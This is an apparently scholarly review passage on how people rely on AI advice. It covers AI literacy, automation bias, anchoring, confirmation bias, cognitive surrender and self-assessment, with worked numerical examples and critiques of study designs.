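Tully and colleagues found the opposite across seven studies, with less AI-literate people typically more receptive to AI. One study compared 27 countries and measured literacy using figures on AI education, skills and jobs. In another, undergraduates with lower test scores were more willing to use AI for their assignments. In a third, people with lower scores reported having used AI more over the previous six months, even after the researchers accounted for general knowledge and readiness to adopt technology. If that result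 is general, a scale that counts frequent use as a sign of literacy, as the Park questionnaire does, combines two things that tend to be negatively correlated.

Tully and colleagues propose that people with lower AI literacy are more receptive to AI because it seems more magical to them. Consider an AI that predicts how funny a joke is. Someone who knows little about AI may think it must have a sense of humour, and feel awe. Someone who knows that it matches patterns in earlier jokes has less reason to be impressed. In their data, a sense of magic accounted statistically for the link between literacy and receptivity. Opinions of AI's abilities did not explain the link, since people with higher literacy generally thought AI more capable and more ethical, and feared it less, yet were less eager to use it.

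The pattern depended on the task. For tasks that people did not think required human qualities, participants with higher AI literacy were more receptive. Much of the research on AI advice uses tasks of this kind, such as logic questions and computer code, so the main result may not apply there.

Being willing to use AI is also different from relying on it too much. These studies show who wants AI's help, but none of them measured whether people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. A student who uses a chatbot for every assignment might check everything it writes, while one who rarely uses it might copy its answers without checking. The comparison between countries is even weaker evidence about individuals, because countries with more AI expertise differ from others in many ways.

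### Literacy and the use of advice

In *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025) set out to reconcile conflicting findings on how familiarity with AI and knowledge of it relate to reliance on its advice. The study's protocol summarises two of them. In 2021, Jacobs and colleagues reported that clinicians who said they were unfamiliar with AI were seven times as likely as familiar ones to choose treatments in line with its recommendations. In 2023, Pinski and colleagues found that giving some participants information about AI to read increased the share of decisions they handed over to the AI by 14.1 percentage points.

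The "seven times as likely" figure from Jacobs and colleagues makes more sense as a ratio of odds than of probabilities. If it compared probabilities, clinicians familiar with AI could have agreed with it at most one time in seven, since the rate for unfamiliar clinicians can't exceed 100%. With an odds ratio of seven, if familiar clinicians agreed with the AI in half of cases, unfamiliar ones would agree in about 88%. That is still a large gap in agreement with recommendations in general. The protocol cites the figure as a sign of over-reliance, but establishing that would require knowing how often each group followed wrong recommendations. Clinicians who are unfamiliar with AI may also differ from their colleagues in age, training or confidence in their own choices.

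In the experiment by Pinski and colleagues, the AI improved participants' performance on average, so delegating more decisions to it was often sensible. Participants who had read about AI delegated more, but then said they were less likely to use AI in future.

Leffrang and colleagues designed a programming experiment to see what happens when advice is bad. In the protocol, participants write code for each of three tasks, see code for the same task from GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, and may then revise their own. After each task, they learn how well their code and Copilot's performed. One group gets faulty code on the second task, and the other gets good code every time.

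The faulty code contains an error typical of such tools. In one task, the programmer must remove incomplete rows from a table of job advertisements. Copilot has access to the programmer's code but not the data file, so it has to guess the column names. The correct version lists five columns. The faulty version also lists "Location", "Industry" and "Sector", which look just as plausible but are not in the file.

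In *Imperfections of Machine Learning*, Leffrang (2025) reports an experiment with 542 participants. People with higher AI literacy took less advice, especially when it was bad. Leffrang notes that this mistrust helps when the advice is bad but may do harm when it is good.

The pattern described as "especially when it was bad" could mean that AI-literate people discriminated better between right and wrong advice, but a higher acceptance threshold alone can also produce it. Suppose someone with a d′ of 1 accepts 93% of right advice and 69% of wrong advice. If they become more cautious while d′ stays at 1, they might accept 84% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice. Their acceptance of wrong advice falls by 19 points and their acceptance of right advice by only 9, although they are no better at telling the two apart.

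The planned measure, weight of advice adapted to code, adds some uncertainty because code can change in many ways, whereas a numerical estimate can only move towards the advice or away from it. A programmer who saw Copilot's mistake and rewrote their own code differently could be scored as having taken the advice.

### Relationships that are not straight lines

The direction of the relationship may also depend on how much people already know. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task set in a national-security context. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to algorithms. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most. People who know a little about AI may be impressed by it without knowing where it fails.

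Leffrang reports a different curve in a study of 115 people who estimated football players' market values with advice from an algorithm. Participants with low or high statistical literacy used the advice more than those with moderate literacy. The two studies measured different kinds of knowledge on different tasks, so they do not directly contradict each other, but neither establishes a general rule.

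A single correlation can misrepresent this kind of curve. The coefficient r measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. If reliance rises with knowledge and then falls, r can be close to zero even though knowledge matters. A study of beginners and a study of experts could also find correlations in opposite directions, because each covers only part of the curve.

### Literacy and appropriate reliance among students

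*Trust and Reliance on AI in Education* (Pitts, Rani and Mildort, 2026) is the most direct test of whether AI-literate people rely on AI appropriately. In the study, 432 undergraduates on computing-related courses had to work out what 14 short pieces of Python code would produce. A chatbot recommended and explained an answer to each. Eight recommendations were right, and the other six were deliberately misleading. GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, answered any follow-up questions from the students.

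Students accepted 86% of the misleading recommendations and rejected only 2% of the correct ones. They responded appropriately in 61.8% of cases, compared with the 57.1% they would have reached by accepting every recommendation. On average, their own judgement therefore added less than one problem out of 14. Because the study used a one-stage procedure, some of the correct answers counted as accepted advice must have come from students who solved the problem themselves.

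Before the task, students rated their understanding of AI and its limitations on four items. These ratings were almost uncorrelated with appropriate reliance (r = .03). Students reported their trust in the chatbot after the task, and those who trusted it more relied on it less appropriately (r = −.42). Part of this correlation may be because students who caught the chatbot's mistakes then trusted it less.

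Literacy did make a small difference when Pitts and colleagues considered it together with trust. Based on their model, the estimated benefit of one standard deviation more literacy is about 2 percentage points of appropriate reliance, or roughly a quarter of a problem, for students whose trust was one standard deviation below average, and zero for those whose trust was one standard deviation above. Students who rated their AI literacy higher also reported slightly more trust in the chatbot after the task (r = .15), which helps explain why the small benefit disappears in the overall correlation.

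Hossain's survey of 382 undergraduates suggests that AI literacy may affect how students rely on AI more than how much they rely on it. It sorts students into four types of AI user in academic writing, including "strategic" users, who are deliberate and critical, and "dependent" users, who leave the thinking to the AI. AI literacy predicted a student's type, but the amount of reliance depended instead on how useful students thought AI was and how well they expected to do with it.

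This distinction could reconcile some of the conflicting results, since a literate person might use AI a lot and check it carefully. But only 4.5% of the students, about 17 people, were dependent users, which is a small sample for studying who becomes dependent. The types also describe how students write with AI, and the survey did not test whether strategic users caught more of the AI's errors.

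### The argument from literacy to appropriate reliance

The idea that AI literacy leads to appropriate reliance is intuitive, and versions of it appear in both Hossain's paper and the protocol by Leffrang and colleagues. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. AI-literate people know that AI systems make mistakes, and what kinds of mistakes they make.
2. People who know this can recognise a wrong answer when they see one.
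3. People who recognise a wrong answer reject it, and they accept the advice otherwise.
4. So AI-literate people rely on AI appropriately.

Many people would add a practical conclusion, that teaching AI literacy will make people rely on AI appropriately.

The argument is partly circular if literacy is defined broadly. Long and Magerko include the ability to evaluate AI critically, and Raees and Papangelis cite a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. If "literate" means "able to evaluate AI's answers", literate people will recognise wrong answers by definition. The argument can be tested only if literacy means knowledge of AI, or whatever a questionnaire measures.

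Whether AI-literate people know AI's limits depends on how researchers identify them. In the study by Pitts and colleagues, students' ratings of their AI literacy correlated with their ratings of their programming knowledge (r = .51) and their confidence in programming (r = .38). Students who know programming may also tend to know about AI, or some students may rate themselves highly on everything, in which case the literacy score partly measures confidence. The four literacy items gave consistent results, but they could all be measuring confidence. Self-rated programming knowledge did not predict appropriate reliance either (r = −.04), although the task consisted entirely of programming problems. This is a reason to doubt that self-ratings reflect the skills the task needed. People who rate their literacy highly may also overestimate how well they perform with AI.

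A knowledge test is better evidence of AI literacy, but people who score high may still not know where AI fails. Someone could earn many points for knowing technical terms and regulations without knowing that a chatbot may invent a source.

**The weakest step is the assumption that knowing AI's limits lets people recognise wrong answers.** Knowing how reliable AI is in general does not show someone which answers are wrong. Suppose a student knew that the chatbot was wrong on exactly six of the 14 Python problems, but not which six. If the student rejected six recommendations at random, they would correctly accept or reject 7.1 of the 14 on average, compared with eight if they accepted everything.

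To find the errors, the student has to trace the code. That takes knowledge of Python, which a course about AI would not normally teach. Similarly, a doctor checking a diagnosis or a lawyer checking a contract needs medical or legal knowledge that such a course would not normally teach.

Some knowledge of AI does help people judge particular answers, however, because they can use it to decide what to check. A programmer who knows that Copilot has no access to the data file has good reason to compare the column names in its code with those in the file, which takes a few seconds and catches the error. Knowing only that "AI can make mistakes" would not give the programmer anything specific to check. The argument is therefore more plausible for knowledge of how a particular system fails on a particular kind of task than for AI literacy in general.

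**People reject the wrong answers they recognise and accept the rest.** Recognising errors usually takes effort, and Pitts and colleagues draw on the idea that people weigh that effort against the likely value of checking, often unconsciously. A literate person with a deadline may decide that checking is not worth it and accept an answer they could have shown to be wrong. The students' 86% acceptance rate could reflect errors they looked for and missed, or errors they never looked for, and the study cannot separate the two.

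People can also reject good advice. In the programming experiment, participants with higher AI literacy took less advice overall, so some of them may have rejected good code along with the bad.

Even a strong correlation between AI literacy and appropriate reliance would not show that teaching literacy improves reliance. People who know a lot about AI may also have more education, more practice with computers or a habit of questioning what they read, and any of these could be the reason they handle advice well. A course would give students the knowledge without the habits or the years of practice. The influence could also run the other way, if people who check AI's answers learn about its limits by catching its mistakes.

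Experiments that randomly assign people to learn about AI avoid this problem. Pinski and colleagues gave people reading material that led them to delegate more to a mostly helpful AI, but this does not show what they would have done with bad advice. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave school students a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails, but the students continued to accept its wrong answers.

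## Accepting the AI's answer too readily

Researchers often attribute over-reliance like that of Puppart and Aru's students to automation bias, anchoring or confirmation bias. These are easy to confuse because all three can lead to the same mistake.

### Telling the biases apart

Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations despite contrary evidence, can cause errors of commission and omission. A radiologist makes an error of commission by reporting a tumour because the software marked a harmless shadow, and an error of omission by missing a real tumour because the software did not mark it.

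Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to an initial piece of information. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number can pull people's estimates towards it. One explanation is that people start from the number and adjust, but stop too early. The anchor can be the AI's advice or, if people answer before seeing the advice, their own first answer.

Confirmation bias is people's tendency to seek out and accept information that fits what they already believe. It can cause over-reliance on AI advice that agrees with them and under-reliance on advice that does not.

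Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia, sees that the AI also suggests pneumonia, and makes that diagnosis, which is wrong. The doctor may have deferred to the software, failed to adjust away from its answer, or welcomed support for an existing suspicion. A single case cannot show which, but an experiment can, by changing one thing about the advice at a time:

| Bias | What the researcher changes | What the bias predicts |
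|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Whether the same advice appears to come from software or from a person | People accept it more often from software |
| Anchoring on the advice | Whether people see the advice before or after forming their own view, or whether it is a number they know to be arbitrary | Advice seen early has more influence, and even an arbitrary number has some |
| Confirmation bias | Whether equally reliable advice agrees or conflicts with the person's first answer | People give more weight to advice that agrees |

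Comparing software with a person is fair only if participants think both advisers are equally accurate. Otherwise, they may have a good reason to prefer the software.

Many studies measure these biases without such comparisons. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall. But in about 7% of cases, experts replaced an accurate first estimate with a wrong one after inaccurate advice, which Rosbach and colleagues count as automation bias. They also found that the AI's estimates influenced the final answers almost as much as the experts' own earlier estimates did, which they count as anchoring.

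Neither result separates bias from other explanations. The experts never made a second estimate without the AI, so some of the 7% may be ordinary variation between two attempts at a hard task. Giving the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own may also have been sensible. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving about 50% of the way towards well-intentioned, independent advice is generally rational, and that people typically move only about 30%.

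*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), a study of confirmation bias with the same design, found that experts followed the AI more closely when its estimate resembled their own mistaken one. It also describes an experiment by Rosenbacke in which doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Hardly any doctors revised a wrong decision after the AI agreed with it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. But agreement between two independent judgements is a good reason to be more confident in both, so evidence of confirmation bias has to show that people give agreement too much weight or disagreement too little.

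Advice can also change how sure people are without changing their answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists changed their rating of a mammogram in 9.7% of readings after seeing an AI's output, but their confidence changed in 19.2%, usually upwards. This study also didn't have trainees reread the images without AI, so a second look alone may have raised their confidence.

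### A model of biased judgement

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, use a modified form of Bayes' theorem to describe how a biased person combines evidence with AI advice. For a question with two possible answers, the odds in favour of one of them are

odds = (own evidence)^α × (AI advice)^β × (prior odds)^γ

The prior odds are how likely the answer seemed before the person looked at the case. Of the other two terms, one is the probability of seeing this evidence if the answer is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is wrong. The other is the same ratio for the AI's advice. For a rational person, every exponent is 1, and they choose the answer if the final odds are above 1.

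Imagine a doctor deciding whether a patient has a disease that, before the examination, seems as likely as not. The examination gives odds of 4 to 1 against the disease. The AI's advice is that the disease is present, and this advice is worth odds of 3 to 1 in favour. The odds in favour are therefore

¼ × 3 = ¾

and the doctor should reject the advice. If the doctor doubles the exponent on the AI's advice, the odds become

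¼ × 3² = 9/4

and the doctor accepts it. The decision changes as soon as β passes about 1.26, so a moderate bias is enough when the evidence is nearly balanced.

Rastogi and colleagues represent anchoring on the AI by β above 1, and confirmation bias by γ above 1. Suppose the doctor starts with odds of 2 to 1 against the disease, the examination is inconclusive, and the AI's advice again favours the disease by 3 to 1. The odds of disease are then ½ × 3 = 3/2, so the doctor should accept the advice. If γ is 2, the starting odds are squared, the result falls to ¼ × 3 = ¾, and the doctor rejects the advice. Confirmation bias therefore causes under-reliance here, unlike the over-reliance that anchoring caused in the earlier example.

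The exponents can describe other biases too. A distorted α represents people who notice only the facts that support their decision. A β below −1 represents the "weak evidence effect", in which a weak argument for an answer pushes people towards the opposite answer.

The model does not separate automation bias from anchoring. A doctor who defers to software because it is software and a doctor who adjusts too little from whatever advice comes first would both have a high β. Researchers also cannot work out β from behaviour alone, because a doctor who thinks the AI's advice is worth 3 to 1 but doubles the exponent makes the same decisions as an unbiased doctor who thinks it is worth 9 to 1. Accurate information about the AI's record should help the doctor who overrates it, but may do little for the one who gives its advice more weight than they think it deserves.

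The formula also assumes that the person's evidence and the AI's advice are independent given the true answer. If the same blurred patch on a scan misleads both the doctor and the AI, multiplying the two ratios counts that patch twice. A careful doctor would then use a β below 1.

### Time and effort

If people adjust too little from the AI's answer because adjusting takes effort, more time should help. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with 47 people recruited online, who used ten facts about each school student, such as absences and past failures, to predict whether the student had passed a class. After 15 practice predictions with feedback, participants made 36 predictions while seeing the AI's prediction, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. For eight of the students, the researchers showed participants the opposite of a correct AI prediction.

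Participants rejected 48% of these reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They rejected about 10% of the other predictions under either time limit. So the extra time helped them pick out advice they had the knowledge to correct, rather than making them more sceptical of all advice.

It is less clear that the extra time reduced anchoring. People with 25 seconds could also take in more facts about the student, which would improve their own judgment without changing the weight they gave the AI's prediction. To separate these explanations, the experiment would have needed a group that made the same predictions without advice at each time limit.

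In a larger experiment with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues gave some participants 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Another group had the same time limits and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. Participants knew three facts about each student that the AI did not use, so they had information to add. The table shows accuracy on the questions that the AI got wrong with low confidence.

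| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI advice, 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| Advice, 18 seconds for every question | 36.4% |
| Advice, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 36.2% |
| Advice, 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 43.8% |

Extra time alone barely helped people who received wrong advice. Those with 25 seconds scored 24 percentage points lower than people who had the same time and no advice. Accuracy was higher when participants also saw the AI's confidence, but no group saw the confidence without the special time limits, so seeing it may account for most of the improvement. Advice did not improve accuracy overall. Across all questions, the four advice groups scored between 61.0% and 61.9%, and people without advice scored 61.9%.

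Participants who got more time on the AI's weakest questions, without being told why, agreed with it less often when it was confident (84%, against about 88% with the other two time schedules). Rastogi and colleagues suspect that spending longer on those questions had the side effect of making the AI seem worse than it was.

The pathologists relied more on the AI under a time limit. Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure did not make wrong advice replace accurate estimates more often, but the resulting errors were larger. In the confirmation study, time pressure weakened experts' tendency to favour advice that matched their own mistakes, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

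People may also accept a wrong answer because correcting it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work, and people with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer. More time to think may not help people who notice an error but leave it because fixing it is tedious.

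### Expertise as a protection

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast scans, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
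|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the AI's advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones but still got more than half of the cases wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that rated a mammogram too high on the scale.

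The researchers did not compare these results with readings made without the AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read, so the advice may not have caused all of the drop. Without that comparison, it is also unclear how much the experts resisted the advice and how much they were simply better at reading those mammograms.

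In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians and trainees each reviewed four real cases and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. They judged two cases without AI. For the other two, software underlined relevant behaviours in the notes and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees were never correct, while participants who had completed their medical training were correct 67% of the time. When the suggestion was right, trainees were correct 69% of the time and fully trained participants 56%.

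The contrast is statistically significant (p = .031), but the results with wrong advice come from only four decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians, involving only two children. In one child's notes, the researchers had accidentally left a sentence stating that the child had autism, while the software suggested that the child did not. Four of the six people who saw this suggestion made the wrong decision, as did three of the six who read the notes without the suggestion. The study is consistent with a protective effect of training but is weak evidence for one.

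In a larger randomised trial, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 111 medical students diagnostic questions with correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations made students significantly less accurate than those given none. The correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, even though the researchers had rigorously verified them, according to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, a commentary that discusses the trial. Students who received misleading explanations were also about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so their confidence did not help them tell which answers to check.

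Experienced doctors seem less vulnerable to persuasive explanations. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which a language model's explanations improved laypeople's diagnoses by about 13% when the AI was right and worsened them by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale, and this protection grew with clinical experience. Rosbach and colleagues also found that the pathologists with more professional experience relied less on the AI, though this finding includes reliance on right advice as well as wrong.

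The Rastogi model shows how expertise could protect people without making them less biased. In the earlier example, the doctor's examination gave odds of 4 to 1 against the disease, and doubling the AI's exponent reversed the decision. Suppose a specialist notices more in the same examination and gets odds of 10 to 1 against. With the same doubled exponent, the odds in favour are 9/10, and the specialist still rejects the advice. On this account, the protection comes from knowing the task and should disappear when experts meet a case outside their field. This would also explain why knowledge of AI is no substitute for knowing the task. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI literacy.

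### Cognitive surrender

Most of these studies show people advice without their asking for it, whereas chatbot users decide whether to ask. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole, for example by using a calculator while working out a budget.

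The experiments used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and the solver has to say when it covered half the lake. The answer is day 47, but many people think of day 24. Participants could ask a version of ChatGPT for help. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short, confident explanation either way.

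In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to the chatbot, which they consulted on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot's answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. These two figures include puzzles on which they didn't consult it. People with access also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those working alone.

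Treating the two follow rates as acceptance of right and wrong advice gives a d′ of about 0.62 and a criterion of −1.14. These participants could somewhat tell right answers from wrong ones, but their acceptance threshold was so low that they followed most of the wrong answers as well as most of the right ones.

Another experiment, with 450 participants, tested whether incentives and feedback would make people think harder. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They followed the AI's wrong answers 57.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% in the control group, and its right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%). By the same calculation, d′ was about 1.2 with incentives and feedback and 0.3 without, so participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just less willing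 to accept the AI's advice. Because they received payment and feedback together, the experiment cannot show which mattered.

However, the incentives did not remove the harm from wrong advice. They raised the share of puzzles people solved unaided from 42% to 64%. When a wrong answer was available from the chatbot, the incentive group solved 45.5%, more than the control group's 30.7% but almost 19 points below its own unaided rate.

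In an experiment with 485 people, time pressure barely changed how often participants who consulted a chatbot followed its wrong answers (72% with a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle, 75% without it). The limit did reduce unaided accuracy, from 47% to 33%.

In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. In the time-pressure experiment, trust predicted following the AI's answers in general, but the link with intelligence did not reappear.

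Shaw and Nave measured how often people adopted wrong answers, but "minimal scrutiny" is an interpretation, because they did not observe how people reached their answers. A participant who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would look the same in the data as one who copied the answer at once.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

These puzzle experiments compared right answers with wrong ones, but a person who isn't sure can also decline to answer, which is often the best choice in medicine or law. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this choice in five experiments with 3,132 people.

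Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always invent an answer. Participants typed their own answers and could always say they didn't know. In the first four experiments (1a to 3), those with access to the AI chose whether to ask it. In experiment 4, its answer appeared automatically.

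Some participants in experiments 2 to 4 gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. The table gives the share of questions on which people declined to answer and the share they got right. Marcoccia and colleagues did not report the share of correct answers for the first two experiments.

| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
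|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With access to the AI, people almost stopped saying "I don't know". Without money at stake, participants with the AI answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for those without it, so some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. Experiment 2 also measured confidence, which rose from an average of 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale when the AI was available. With money at stake, it rose from 37.7 to 73.5.

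Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only for someone who is more than 50% sure. Both groups answered too often, and the AI increased the resulting losses. At the rates in the table, people without the AI would have lost about one cent per question on average, and people with it about six cents.

In experiments 2 and 3, participants asked the AI for help less often when they could lose money (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4, and 4.5 instead of 5.3). Money also improved participants' accuracy with the AI in all three experiments that used payments. It made people a little more willing to say "I don't know", by a similar amount with and without the AI, and most of the gap between the groups remained. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken this effect, but they found no evidence that it did.

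### When following the AI is rational

Someone can follow an AI for good reasons and still appear to have automation bias. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, a person working alone is right on 70, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 34 questions, of which the AI is right on 27 and the person on seven. If the person cannot tell which seven, their best policy is to follow the AI every time, which raises their score from 70 to 90 but also replaces seven correct answers with wrong ones. By the measure that Rosbach and colleagues used with the pathologists, this person has an automation bias rate of 7%.

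*Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* shows the same tradeoff in practice. AI advice corrected 4.1% of inexperienced doctors' diagnoses and changed 1.5% from right to wrong. The advice made their diagnoses more accurate overall, but counting only the harmful changes would make the AI look dangerous to patients.

Marcoccia and colleagues recognise the problem and tried to rule out sensible delegation by choosing questions that the AI would get wrong. But their participants did not know that the AI was nearly always wrong. People who have often received correct answers from chatbots have reason to expect another, especially to a simple question about a film. The researchers also tested the questions on newer models, such as GPT-5.5, which were frequently correct on all but the hardest. Under Fok and Weld's strategy-graded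 standard, in which a decision is judged by what the person knew, many of these participants may have acted reasonably. The experiments show that relying on AI can do harm when it fails unexpectedly, but not that people rely on it irrationally.

The objection also applies to other studies. Rastogi and colleagues told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, and the practice questions were consistent with this. In the smaller experiment, however, the predictions they saw next were only 58% accurate. The odds that the AI's advice is correct are almost 6 to 1 at 85% accuracy, but only about 1.4 to 1 at 58%. A rational participant who believed the researchers would therefore have followed the advice far too often. Dratsch and colleagues first showed radiologists ten correct suggestions in a row, which also gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. Shaw and Nave concede that cognitive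 surrender is not inherently irrational and may be the best policy when the AI is statistically superior.

An experiment can answer the objection if participants have accurate information about the AI. Researchers can tell participants how often it is right on this kind of question, or let them practise on a representative sample. If researchers also measure how well participants do alone, they can use the framework of Guo and colleagues to calculate how often a rational person would switch to the AI's answer. They can also give different groups AIs of different accuracy. If people who know their AI's accuracy follow one that is right 60% of the time as readily as one that is right 90% of the time, trust in a good adviser cannot explain their behaviour.

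A test of bias must also give participants evidence they can use to recognize wrong advice. Rastogi's reversed predictions come close to meeting this requirement. People rejected many of them, and rejected more when they had more time, which suggests that they knew enough to see the errors. The same design would be a much stronger test of bias if it told participants the AI's true accuracy.

Eye tracking can show whether people examined the evidence at all. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, which makes it less likely that they weighed the evidence fully and then deferred to the AI. However,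 looking less can be efficient if the AI rarely misses a cancer, so eye tracking needs to be combined with a measure of the harm from missed cases.

The incentive experiment by Shaw and Nave is the closest of these studies to a direct test. The chatbot was right about half the time, while participants in the incentive group solved 64% of puzzles alone. An average participant would therefore have done worse by following it in every disagreement, and the feedback gave participants a chance to learn this. They still followed most of the wrong answers they received. But each person had only six puzzles with the chatbot available, and a few bad answers may not outweigh years of good experience with such tools. A longer experiment that stated the chatbot's accuracy at the start would show whether people keep following it when they have good reason to stop.

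## Misjudging one's own performance

People choosing between their own answer and an AI's need to judge their own accuracy as well as the AI's. An accurate view of the AI helps little if they misjudge their own accuracy.

Suppose a person answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the AI answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. Only the AI is right on 28% of questions (0.7 × 0.4), and only the person is right on 18% (0.6 × 0.3). The AI is therefore right in 61% of their disagreements, and a person who knows nothing else about the question should switch to its answer. If this person believes they are right 80% of the time, by the same calculation they would expect the AI to be right in only 37% of disagreements, so they would keep their own answer and under-rely on the AI.

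Underrating the AI leads to under-reliance, just as overrating oneself does. Overrating the AI or underrating oneself leads to over-reliance, and *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* describes underconfidence as a known driver of automation bias. Two errors can also cancel out, so someone who overrates both themselves and the AI by ten percentage points will still switch to the AI's answer when they should.

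Researchers measure self-assessment by comparing people's estimates of their performance with their actual performance. They can ask, for example, how many of 20 questions a person got right, or how confident the person is in each answer. A person who knows that they got 12 right, but not which 12, can set a sensible threshold for accepting advice. Knowing which answers are likely to be wrong helps people tell good advice from bad.

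### The Dunning-Kruger effect

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested Cornell University students on humour, logic and grammar, and asked them how well they had done. In one study, 45 students answered 20 logic questions from a guide to the American law school admission test (LSAT). The bottom quarter got 9.6 right on average but thought they had got 14.2. They placed their score at the 62nd percentile, meaning above 62% of their classmates, when it was at the 12th. The top quarter underestimated their score, placing it at the 68th percentile when it was at the 86th.

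Kruger and Dunning proposed that unskilled people carry a "dual burden". Writing a grammatical sentence takes the same knowledge as noticing an ungrammatical one, so people who lack it make mistakes and fail to see them. Kruger and Dunning suggested that the top quarter misjudged their own performance for a different reason, because skilled people assume everyone else finds the test easy too.

To check this, the researchers asked the best and worst performers on the grammar test to grade five classmates' papers. The worst performers graded less accurately than the best, and did not lower their opinion of their own work after seeing better answers. The best performers raised their estimates of their own rank.

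### How statistics can produce the same pattern

When two measurements are imperfectly related, people with extreme results on one tend to have less extreme results on the other. This is called regression to the mean. If self-estimates are only loosely related to scores, people with the lowest and highest scores will therefore give estimates closer to the average.

*Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002), by Krueger and Mueller, combines this with people's general tendency to rate themselves above average. Imagine that nobody has any idea how they did. If everyone guesses the 50th percentile, the bottom quarter overestimates and the top quarter underestimates by equal amounts. If everyone guesses the 65th, the errors become lopsided, much like those in the logic study:

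| Case | Bottom quarter's average error | Top quarter's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone guesses the 50th percentile | +37.5 | −37.5 |
| Everyone guesses the 65th percentile | +52.5 | −22.5 |
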